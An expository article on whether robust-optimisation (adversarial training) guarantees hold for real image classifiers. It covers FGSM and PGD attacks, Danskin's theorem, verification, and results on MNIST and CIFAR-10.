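# Whether robust-optimisation guarantees against adversarial examples hold for real image classifiers

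## Adversarial examples and the robust-optimisation guarantee

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "7". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training tunes the parameters until the network labels a collection of example images correctly. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The change is often too small for a person to see.

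Robust optimisation trains a network against such changes. The trainer first fixes which changes an attacker may make, then looks for parameters that keep the network's loss low under the worst of them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep networks, with a guarantee that no allowed change will fool the network if the worst-case loss is small. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their classifier of handwritten digits kept 89% accuracy and their classifier of small photographs 46%. How far the guarantee holds for photographs depends on exactly what it covers and how closely training achieves that.

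The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change (in Euclidean length) that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value within its allowed range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate numerical search, which succeeded on every network and every image they studied. For AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

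Random noise does far less damage than tailored changes. On handwritten digits, tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%, while noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. Some of the tailored images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker does not always need access to the target network.

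### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the training goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, treated as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution that images and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟. θ denotes the network's parameters. δ is a change added to the image value by value, and the perturbation set 𝒮 contains all the changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

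The inner maximum represents the attacker, who knows θ and picks, for each image, the δ that maximises the loss. The trainer then picks the θ that minimises the average of these worst-case losses. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s.

The perturbation set is usually a ball of radius ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight grey levels. In the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

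### The linear case, where the maximum is exact

For one kind of classifier a line of algebra solves the inner problem. Let a linear classifier compute the score w·x + b, with one weight for each pixel value, and choose between two classes by the sign of the score. Adding δ to the image adds w·δ to the score. To push the score down as far as an ℓ∞ ball permits, the attacker lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every one that has a negative weight by ε. The score falls by

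$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

and no allowed change can do worse. (Pixels already close to black or white cannot always move the full ε, so for real images this is a slight overestimate.)

If a small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, ε = 8/255, and the average absolute weight is 0.01, the attack shifts the score by only about 0.0003 per pixel value, but by 3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.96, in total. Under logistic regression, a score of 0.9 means 71% confidence in the correct class, and the attack lowers it to just below zero, so the image is misclassified. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel value independently moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

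Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples in general arise because small changes to many pixels add up. Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the combined effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after the exact worst-case change at ε = 0.25.

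The linear case also allows an exact guarantee. If the score favours the correct class by more than ε times the sum of absolute weights, no attack in the ball can succeed. If the margin is smaller, the attack above succeeds (ignoring pixels at the edge of their range). The same formula gives both the best attack and the proof of safety. Deep networks have no such formula, and nearly everything discussed below follows from having to approximate it.

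### FGSM and PGD

The obvious approximation is to treat a deep network as if it were linear near the image. Goodfellow and colleagues called the result the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether a small increase in each pixel value raises or lowers the loss. FGSM changes every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. For a linear classifier, this is the exact worst case. On a maxout digit classifier, FGSM with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 89.4%. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, its error under FGSM fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error under FGSM at 86% to 90%, as expected from the cancelling in the linear example.

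A network trained with FGSM may learn to resist FGSM and little else. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture course at the Swiss institute EPFL, gives results for a network trained this way on small photographs. At the end of training, its accuracy was 75% on unaltered images, 94% under FGSM, and 1.5% under a ten-step attack with the same limit on how much each image could change. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure and attributed it to overfitting, because the one-step method produces such a narrow set of attacked images that the network can learn those images specifically.

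Their own choice for the inner problem was projected gradient descent, PGD, which takes many small steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The superscript t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the perturbation set if a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack moves up the gradient to increase the loss. It usually starts from a random point in the ball, so repeated runs can explore different parts of it. For small photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two grey levels each in a ball of radius eight grey levels. Four steps are enough to get from the centre to the edge, which leaves three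 to adjust the perturbation.

### A round of adversarial training, and Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training puts PGD inside the ordinary training loop. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the parameters θ fixed and run PGD on each image to get an attacked version.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked images, as if they were the real training data.
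4. Average these gradients and move θ a small step against the average.

The attacks on the next batch use the new parameters, so they adapt as the network changes. With seven PGD steps, each image needs seven gradient computations on top of the usual one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

The third step needs justification because the trainer is trying to reduce the worst-case loss, and the worst δ changes as θ changes. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the trainer can ignore the change in δ. The conditions are that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss in θ exists everywhere and varies continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* then attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. If several perturbations tie, the slope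 of the worst-case loss in a given direction is the largest of the slopes that the tied perturbations give.

Real networks break these conditions in more than one way. Standard components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and max-pooling put kinks in the loss, so the gradient does not exist everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, which training will never hit exactly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a general version of the theorem that covers the kinks.

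The inexact maximum is a more serious problem. PGD stops at a local maximum, and the same work points out that a suboptimal δ can give a useless update direction, or even a zero one that stalls training. Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still applies if the perturbation set is shrunk to a region where the δ found is the best. This shows that the step makes progress against the attack PGD found, but not that it makes progress against the true worst case. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and defends adversarial training because it works in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

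Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary stating that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation δ must lower the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. The corollary is false because several perturbations can tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted it with a counterexample. Cevher, one of the co-authors, teaches a very simple one in which the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1 to maximise θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ ties, and δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step against that gradient to θ = −1 raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 1.

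With a single parameter, θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have reduced the worst-case loss. Adding a second parameter shows that a gradient step can fail even when the loss can be reduced. If the attacker chooses δ to maximise 3δθ₁ + θ₂, the worst case is 3|θ₁| + θ₂. At the origin, δ = 1 gives the gradient (3, 1). Stepping against it to (−3t, −t) raises the worst case by 9t − t = 8t for any t > 0, although lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced it. Moving along the gradient does raise the worst-case loss, but the proof is faulty because it relies on the unproved step that moving the other way lowers it. When several values of δ tie for the maximum, both directions can raise the loss.

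This probably doesn't matter much in practice, though that is unclear. Cevher remarks that the missing descent property does not seem to do harm. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the correct reading of the theorem, and it made faster progress early on. But they report that plain PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common rescaling layer), and that current theory cannot explain why.

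There is also no general proof that the procedure reaches a good solution. Some statements of the theorem, such as the one in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), require the loss to be convex in the parameters, which a deep network's loss is not. For least squares under ℓ2 changes, where the loss is convex, *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) shows that the robust problem has a single minimiser and that from any other point some learning rate leads towards it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that a different procedure, in which an attacker and a trainer take turns giving their best response, may never converge even for a linear classifier.

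### What a small worst-case loss rules out

The lack of a convergence proof would be tolerable if someone could check the finished network's worst-case loss, because the guarantee depends on that value and not on how training reached it. With cross-entropy, if the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct label has more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so no attack succeeds. The share of images open to attack is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by ln 2. An average of 0.1 would leave at most about 14% of images vulnerable. At an average of 0.69 or more, the bound guarantees nothing, so even the best possible θ gives a useful guarantee only if its average worst-case loss is low.

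Nobody observes the worst-case loss of a large network. PGD finds one change to the image and computes the loss there, but the true maximum could be much higher. PGD therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the guarantee needs an upper bound.

Mądry and colleagues offered experimental evidence that the gap is small. For five images from each of their two datasets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, and granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The experiment is good evidence of what gradient methods tend to find, but an ℓ∞ ball around a small colour photograph has 2 to the power of 3,072 corners, so 100,000 starts sample almost none of it.

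PGD can also fail to find an adversarial example even when it finds the highest loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that the change with the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error. Suppose there are four classes, and one allowed change gives the correct class a probability of 0.26 and the others 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Another allowed change gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51. The first change has the higher loss (1.35 against 0.71), but the classifier still labels the image correctly. A perfect maximiser of the loss would therefore choose the first change and miss the second, which causes an error.

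Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such a loss voids all guarantees. That is too strong when the true worst-case loss is below ln 2, because then no attack can succeed, but it fairly describes networks with a higher loss, which are the ones in dispute. They propose running a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeping the one that comes closest to overtaking the correct label. In Cevher's table, a PGD-trained network for small photographs keeps 45.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 43.6% under ten steps of this attack.

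Adversarial training by itself therefore does not prove that a network is robust. Two measurements bound the true share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated set of attacks. This is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may fool the network on more images. The standard test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that the network has been proved to classify correctly under every allowed change. This is a lower bound, since a proof method may fail on an image that is in fact safe. If the network classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly under every attack tried, and 400 are certified, the true share is between 40% and 60%, provided that both counts refer to the same network, norm and radius.

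Proving robustness takes a lot of computation. The German applied machine learning organisation appliedAI explains in an overview that exact verification searches the whole perturbation set and works only for small networks. Methods that need less computation become less effective as the allowed change grows. For larger networks, the main methods compute bounds layer by layer, average the network's answers over random noise (which gives a proof with a small stated probability of error), or limit how fast the output can change with the input.

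### Where the guarantee can fail

A classifier with a low training loss can still fail against real attackers for three reasons. The attack used in training may miss the true worst case, robustness on training images may not carry over to test images, and real attackers may make changes outside the perturbation set. A proof of robustness rules out the first problem but not, by itself, the other two.

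The min-max formula averages over the whole distribution 𝒟, but the trainer has only a finite sample from it. A network could have a tiny worst-case loss on every training image and still misclassify perturbed versions of new ones. The robust generalisation gap measures this as the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Running a proof method on the test images avoids relying on the training set. Once the classifier is in use, though, new photographs have no known labels, so a proof can establish only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong.

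The perturbation set is a mathematical convenience. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference to a person, but it changes pixel values along sharp edges by far more than the 8/255 allowed, so the shifted image lies outside the set and the guarantee does not cover it. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for sets that better match what people perceive as similar.

The customary radii are conventions too, and they differ between the three datasets on which most of the evidence rests.

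| Dataset | Content | Image size (values per image) | Classes | Training images | Customary ℓ∞ radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 (784) | 10 | 60,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 × 3 (3,072) | 10 | 50,000 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | varies; usually cropped to 224 × 224 × 3 (150,528) | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

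The MNIST radius is almost ten times that of CIFAR-10. It is tolerable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a change of 0.3 leaves the two distinguishable. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which limits how large the radius can be. Photographs depend on finer differences in shade, so their radii are smaller. Some critics find even those too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors spot AutoAttack's images at 8/255 almost perfectly, and argues that results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to larger images. The detection result does not show whether the classifier itself errs. It matters for a system that has a detector, though an attacker who knows about the detector can be expected to adapt.

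Results at different radii are not directly comparable. On a single dataset, accuracy under the true worst case cannot rise as ε grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Across datasets, a larger radius does not even imply a harder test. In the linear example, an average weight of 0.01 gave a shift of 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. The same average weight gives a shift of about 23.6 on an ImageNet crop at half the radius, because the crop has 49 times as many input values. A classifier of larger images would normally have smaller weights, so this does not make ImageNet 25 times harder. *RobustBench* (2020), the main public ranking of robust classifiers, accordingly keeps a separate leaderboard for each dataset and norm.

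## The MNIST network of 2017

Robust optimisation had its clearest early success on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The layers had 32 and 64 filters. Each layer was followed by 2 × 2 max-pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units came last. After ordinary training, the network correctly classified 99.2% of clean test digits but only 6.4% of digits perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.3.

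They then trained the same design on PGD images, using 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start. Forty steps can move a pixel by 0.4, which is enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge but not from one edge to the other. The resulting network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 93.2% under a single run of the 40-step attack. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps and one start, and to 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 random starts per image. With 100 steps and 20 starts, which takes 2,000 gradient computations per image, it was 89.3%, the lowest value they found. Attacks they computed on other networks were less effective, leaving accuracy at 95.4% or higher.

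The network had to be large enough for PGD training to work. Mądry and colleagues started from a version with two and four filters and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label, even when ordinary training would have made them accurate.

They also invited others to break the defence through a public contest, *mnist challenge* (2017). They released the weights of a previously secret network in October 2017 and accepted no submissions after May 2022. The best attack that Schott, Rauber and colleagues cited in 2018 reduced accuracy to 88.79%, about half a point below the original figure.

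### The restart experiment

The closer PGD comes to the highest loss in the ball, the more the 89.3% figure means. The main evidence that it comes close is that the losses from 100,000 random starts clustered tightly. Mądry and colleagues also found that the runs did not all end at the same place. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles of nearly 90° to one another, and the loss dipped on the straight line between any two of them. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of nearly equal height. Those peaks were far lower on the PGD-trained network than on the normally trained one.

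The experiment could still have missed a much higher maximum of the loss. If PGD reaches that maximum only from starting points in one millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts would miss it about nine times in ten. The experiment also covered only five of the 10,000 test images.

The accuracy figures are a second reason for caution. Increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so the extra starts found errors on about 280 test images that a single run had missed. This can happen even when the losses are tightly clustered, because the cluster may straddle the boundary between a right and a wrong answer.

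### Why digits suit the defence

MNIST images have few grey pixels, which makes ℓ∞ attacks on them unusually easy to undo. If every pixel in an image is exactly 0 or 1 and an attacker can change each by at most 0.3, black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white pixels stay at or above 0.7. Setting every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 then restores the original image. The same argument works for any attack limit ε below 0.5, which proves that a classifier that applies this step first is as accurate on such images under attack as it is without one.

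The PGD-trained network learned something similar. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter acts on one pixel at a time. It computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel value x, with constants α and β, so it outputs zero for every pixel below a threshold. The rest of the network receives three copies of the digit, cut off at different brightness levels.

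A single filter of this type protects only the dark pixels, because a white pixel lowered to 0.7 still gives a smaller output than before. Two filters can protect both. With α = 1 and thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, the difference

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7)$$

is 0 for every x up to 0.3 and 0.4 for every x from 0.7 upwards, so no change of 0.3 to a pure black or white pixel affects it. Mądry and colleagues do not report whether the later layers combine the filters in this way. They did try to build the features they had seen into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the result on every test image.

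A full threshold at 0.5 works better than the hand-built version. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits reduced to pure black and white. It kept 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3 with no adversarial training, while the same design without the threshold fell to 0%. Most of the remaining errors probably come from grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes, since an attacker can push any value between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold.

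Schott and colleagues conclude that the 2017 defence does little more than this threshold. In their tests, though, the 2017 network kept 88% accuracy at ε = 0.3, 24 points more than the thresholded network. Their claim is better supported by the median size of the smallest successful change, which was 0.34 for both networks. The 2017 network does well up to the radius used in training and gets worse quickly beyond it.

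Photographs have no empty range of brightness in which to put a threshold. If the values in a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of them (190 of 3,072) would lie within 8/255 of 0.5, and an attacker could push them across a threshold set there. A value of 0.49 would rise to 0.52, and the threshold would turn that into a jump from 0 to 1, about 32 times larger than the attacker's change. Using more brightness levels makes each jump smaller but puts more values close to a boundary. A single threshold would also remove most of the shading that distinguishes one object from another.

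The difference between the datasets appears in more than one network architecture. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers across three architectures. The MNIST classifiers were more robust at every stage of training examined, except after the first pass through the data for the largest architecture, where there was no difference. The comparison does not separate the effect of the images from that of the task, since digits may also be easier to tell apart than cats and dogs.

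### Exact verification

For some MNIST networks it is possible to measure how much PGD misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for an adversarial example into a problem that a standard solver can settle either way. The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Each ReLU takes an input x and outputs y, which is either 0 or x. If x is known to lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with l below 0 and u above it, these constraints describe the unit exactly:

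$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge x,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le x - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

The constraints force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = x when a = 1. The solver takes these constraints for every unit, along with the limits on the pixels, and looks for an allowed image on which some wrong label scores higher than the correct one. Any such image is an adversarial example, and if the solver shows that none exists, the original image is certified.

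Each variable a can double the number of cases, so Tjeng and colleagues first computed limits on each unit's input. They started with a fast, rough method and used a slower one only where it could help. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative within the ball needs no variable. In one network of 4,804 units, an average of only 121 per image still needed one.

One small convolutional design was tested on MNIST at four perturbation radii. A separate network was trained for each radius by minimising a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. A solver then determined, for every test image, whether an adversarial example existed within that radius.

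| Radius ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact worst-case accuracy | Missed by PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

Whenever PGD found an adversarial example for an image, the solver found one too, but PGD missed more as the radius grew. At ε = 0.4, it found none for about a fifth of the vulnerable images. Most of the misses were images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball, where few random starts lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one could build a vulnerable network that looks robust under PGD by placing as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the radius.

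None of these networks is the one from 2017. Tjeng and colleagues also verified two PGD-trained networks of their own, but only at ε = 0.1. They resolved every image for a small fully connected network, whose exact accuracy at that radius was 90.26%, compared with 90.97% under PGD. For a convolutional network, they certified 92.79% of images, found that 4.21% had adversarial examples or were misclassified without any perturbation, and reached the limit of 20 minutes per image on the remaining 3%. This network had the same architecture as the ones in the table, but verification took almost 40 times as long as it did for them at the same radius, because PGD training left many more units undecided.

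If PGD also missed 3.09 points on the 2017 network, the network's true accuracy at ε = 0.3 would be about 86%. This estimate is rough because the training differed and the 89.3% already includes 20 restarts. The median of 0.34 makes missed examples plausible, because it shows that attacks succeed on many images just outside the ball. Some of those images may also have an undiscovered adversarial example just inside it.

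### Other norms

The ℓ∞ guarantee does not cover large changes to a few pixels. Schott and colleagues tested the released network under two other limits, one allowing changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.5 and the other allowing changes of any size to at most 12 pixels (the ℓ0 limit). Both limits allow two black pixels to be turned white, a change with a length of about 1.41. They compared the network with ordinary and binarised networks and with two versions of their own classifier, ABS, which learns a model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model fits the image best.

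| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, binarised input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| PGD-trained (2017) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, binarised input | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

When allowed to change 12 pixels, the attacks fooled the 2017 network on every image. The median attack needed only four pixels, compared with nine for the ordinary network, so adversarial training had made this weakness worse. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, but it makes 89% accuracy at ε = 0.3 poor evidence that the network recognises digits as people do. The ABS results show that a classifier can do much better on sparse changes, but they also come from attacks rather than proofs. The approach did not scale easily, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 had only 54% accuracy on clean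 images.

Using PGD, Mądry and colleagues had reported quite good accuracy against ℓ2 changes even at a length of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. In their plot, the median successful change has a length above 5, while Schott and colleagues found a median of 1.4. The medians differ because the groups used different attacks. When Schott and colleagues tested the network at a length of 1.5, its accuracy was 88% under an ℓ2 version of PGD and 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels that the network outputs.

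The learned thresholds probably explain why PGD did so badly. A dark pixel below all three thresholds has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero, and PGD gets no signal that making the pixel much brighter would change the answer. This is consistent with the conjecture that no gradient attack does much better than PGD, but it shows that a gradient attack can fall far short of the worst case. The 88% under ℓ∞ attacks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness, because Schott and colleagues did not run the Boundary Attack in that norm. Every ℓ∞ attack they ran used exact gradients, estimated gradients or adversarial examples from another network.

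### Certified accuracy at ε = 0.3

Later PGD-trained networks resist attack better than the 2017 one but remain just as hard to certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) used PGD to train a larger network that had 99.43% clean accuracy and 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, though the network may still be robust on those images.

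Networks trained to be easy to certify do far better. At ε = 0.3, the best network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy of 75.81%. The best in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues reached 93.95%, with 98.56% accuracy on clean digits. Attacks lowered that network's accuracy to 94.66%, so its true worst-case accuracy is between 93.95% and 94.66%. Even the lower figure is above the 2017 network's 89.3% accuracy under attack.

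## The CIFAR-10 network of 2017 and its successors

Robust optimisation gave about half the robust accuracy on photographs that it had given on digits. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a ResNet, a network whose units each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. They made most of its layers ten times wider, with 160, 320 and 640 filters. After ordinary training on randomly cropped and flipped photographs, the network classified 95.2% of the clean test images correctly. They then trained it on images altered by seven steps of PGD, with changes limited to eight grey levels, and attacked the result in several ways.

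| Attack | Gradients computed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | the network itself | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a second PGD-trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on clean images | 86.0% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack here is PGD with a different loss, which compares the score of the correct label with that of the highest-scoring incorrect label. Increasing ordinary PGD from seven steps to 20 fooled the network on another 420 of the 10,000 test images. Other PGD settings made no significant difference.

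These results also give a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so with 54.2% of the test images misclassified, the average worst-case loss was at least 0.542 × 0.693, or about 0.38. The CIFAR-10 results therefore do not contradict the guarantee, which requires a small worst-case loss that training never achieved.

### Network size

Mądry and colleagues thought the network lacked capacity, meaning that it could represent too narrow a range of functions. They illustrated this with two groups of points in a plane. A straight line may separate the points but still cut through small squares drawn around them, which represent ℓ∞ balls. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend more. A network that cannot bend its boundary enough cannot be robust, however strong the attack used in training.

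To test this, they compared the original ResNet with the wide one. The wide network reached a lower loss under the attack used in training and was less vulnerable to attacks computed on other networks. Without adversarial training, extra width helped only against one-step attacks, and mostly at small radii. They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it, but a comparison of two sizes cannot show how far the improvement would continue.

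Later networks provide a better test of how size affects robustness. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) reports networks of four sizes, each trained with one million synthetic images. On the RobustBench leaderboard, its 18-layer ResNet has a robust accuracy of 56.66%. A network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width has 60.73%, and one with 70 layers and sixteen times the standard width has 64.20%. Increasing the depth to 106 layers at the same width raises this only to 64.58%, so larger networks were more robust, but with this much data the gains had become very small at the largest sizes.

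### Masked gradients

The 45.8% figure is an upper bound, and in 2017 there was good reason to distrust such figures. A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust, or because the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. Researchers call the second case masked or obfuscated gradients.

The learned thresholds of the MNIST network probably had this effect on ℓ2 attacks. Rounding every pixel value to the nearest tenth has it too. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it started and misses adversarial examples that still exist. An attacker can still change the rounded image, because raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56, well within 8/255, changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6.

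An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack rounds the pixels when computing the network's output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left them unchanged. Since rounding to tenths moves no value by more than 0.05, this gradient usually points in a useful direction. Against defences that transform the image at random, attackers use Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over many random transformations.

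Both techniques are standard tools for adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. In *AUTO-ART*, a survey and testing framework, the independent researcher Talluri (2026) credits Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) with showing that masked gradients were a systematic failure. Athalye and colleagues successfully attacked seven defences from the 2018 ICLR conference. Mądry and colleagues presented their work at the same conference, but their network's score has fallen by less than two points since.

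The 2017 results already contained some evidence against gradient masking. Seven-step PGD cut accuracy to 50.0% with the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% with those of a second PGD-trained copy. If masking had made the network's own gradients useless, the copy's gradients should have produced the stronger attack.

A later defence on the RobustBench leaderboard shows a suspicious drop in accuracy. It computes part of its output by solving a differential equation, and it kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.20% when testers added attacks computed on the ordinary network it was built from.

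### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defences can easily choose weak attack settings without meaning to. AutoAttack removes most of that choice because it has no settings to tune. As *RobustBench* describes it, AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy.
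2. The same attack with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, explained below.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

The DLR loss deals with a very simple form of masking. A network gives each label a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let z_y be the score of the correct label, and let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the largest and third-largest scores. Then

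$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct label has a score of 5 and two rivals have 3 and 1, its probability is about 0.87 and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero, and the first attack fails. The DLR loss stays at −0.5, and the attacker can still use its gradient to reduce the correct label's lead.

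*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, because it was ineffective against the models tested there. But Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, the full ensemble gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications for all but one of more than 50 defences, often by over ten points.

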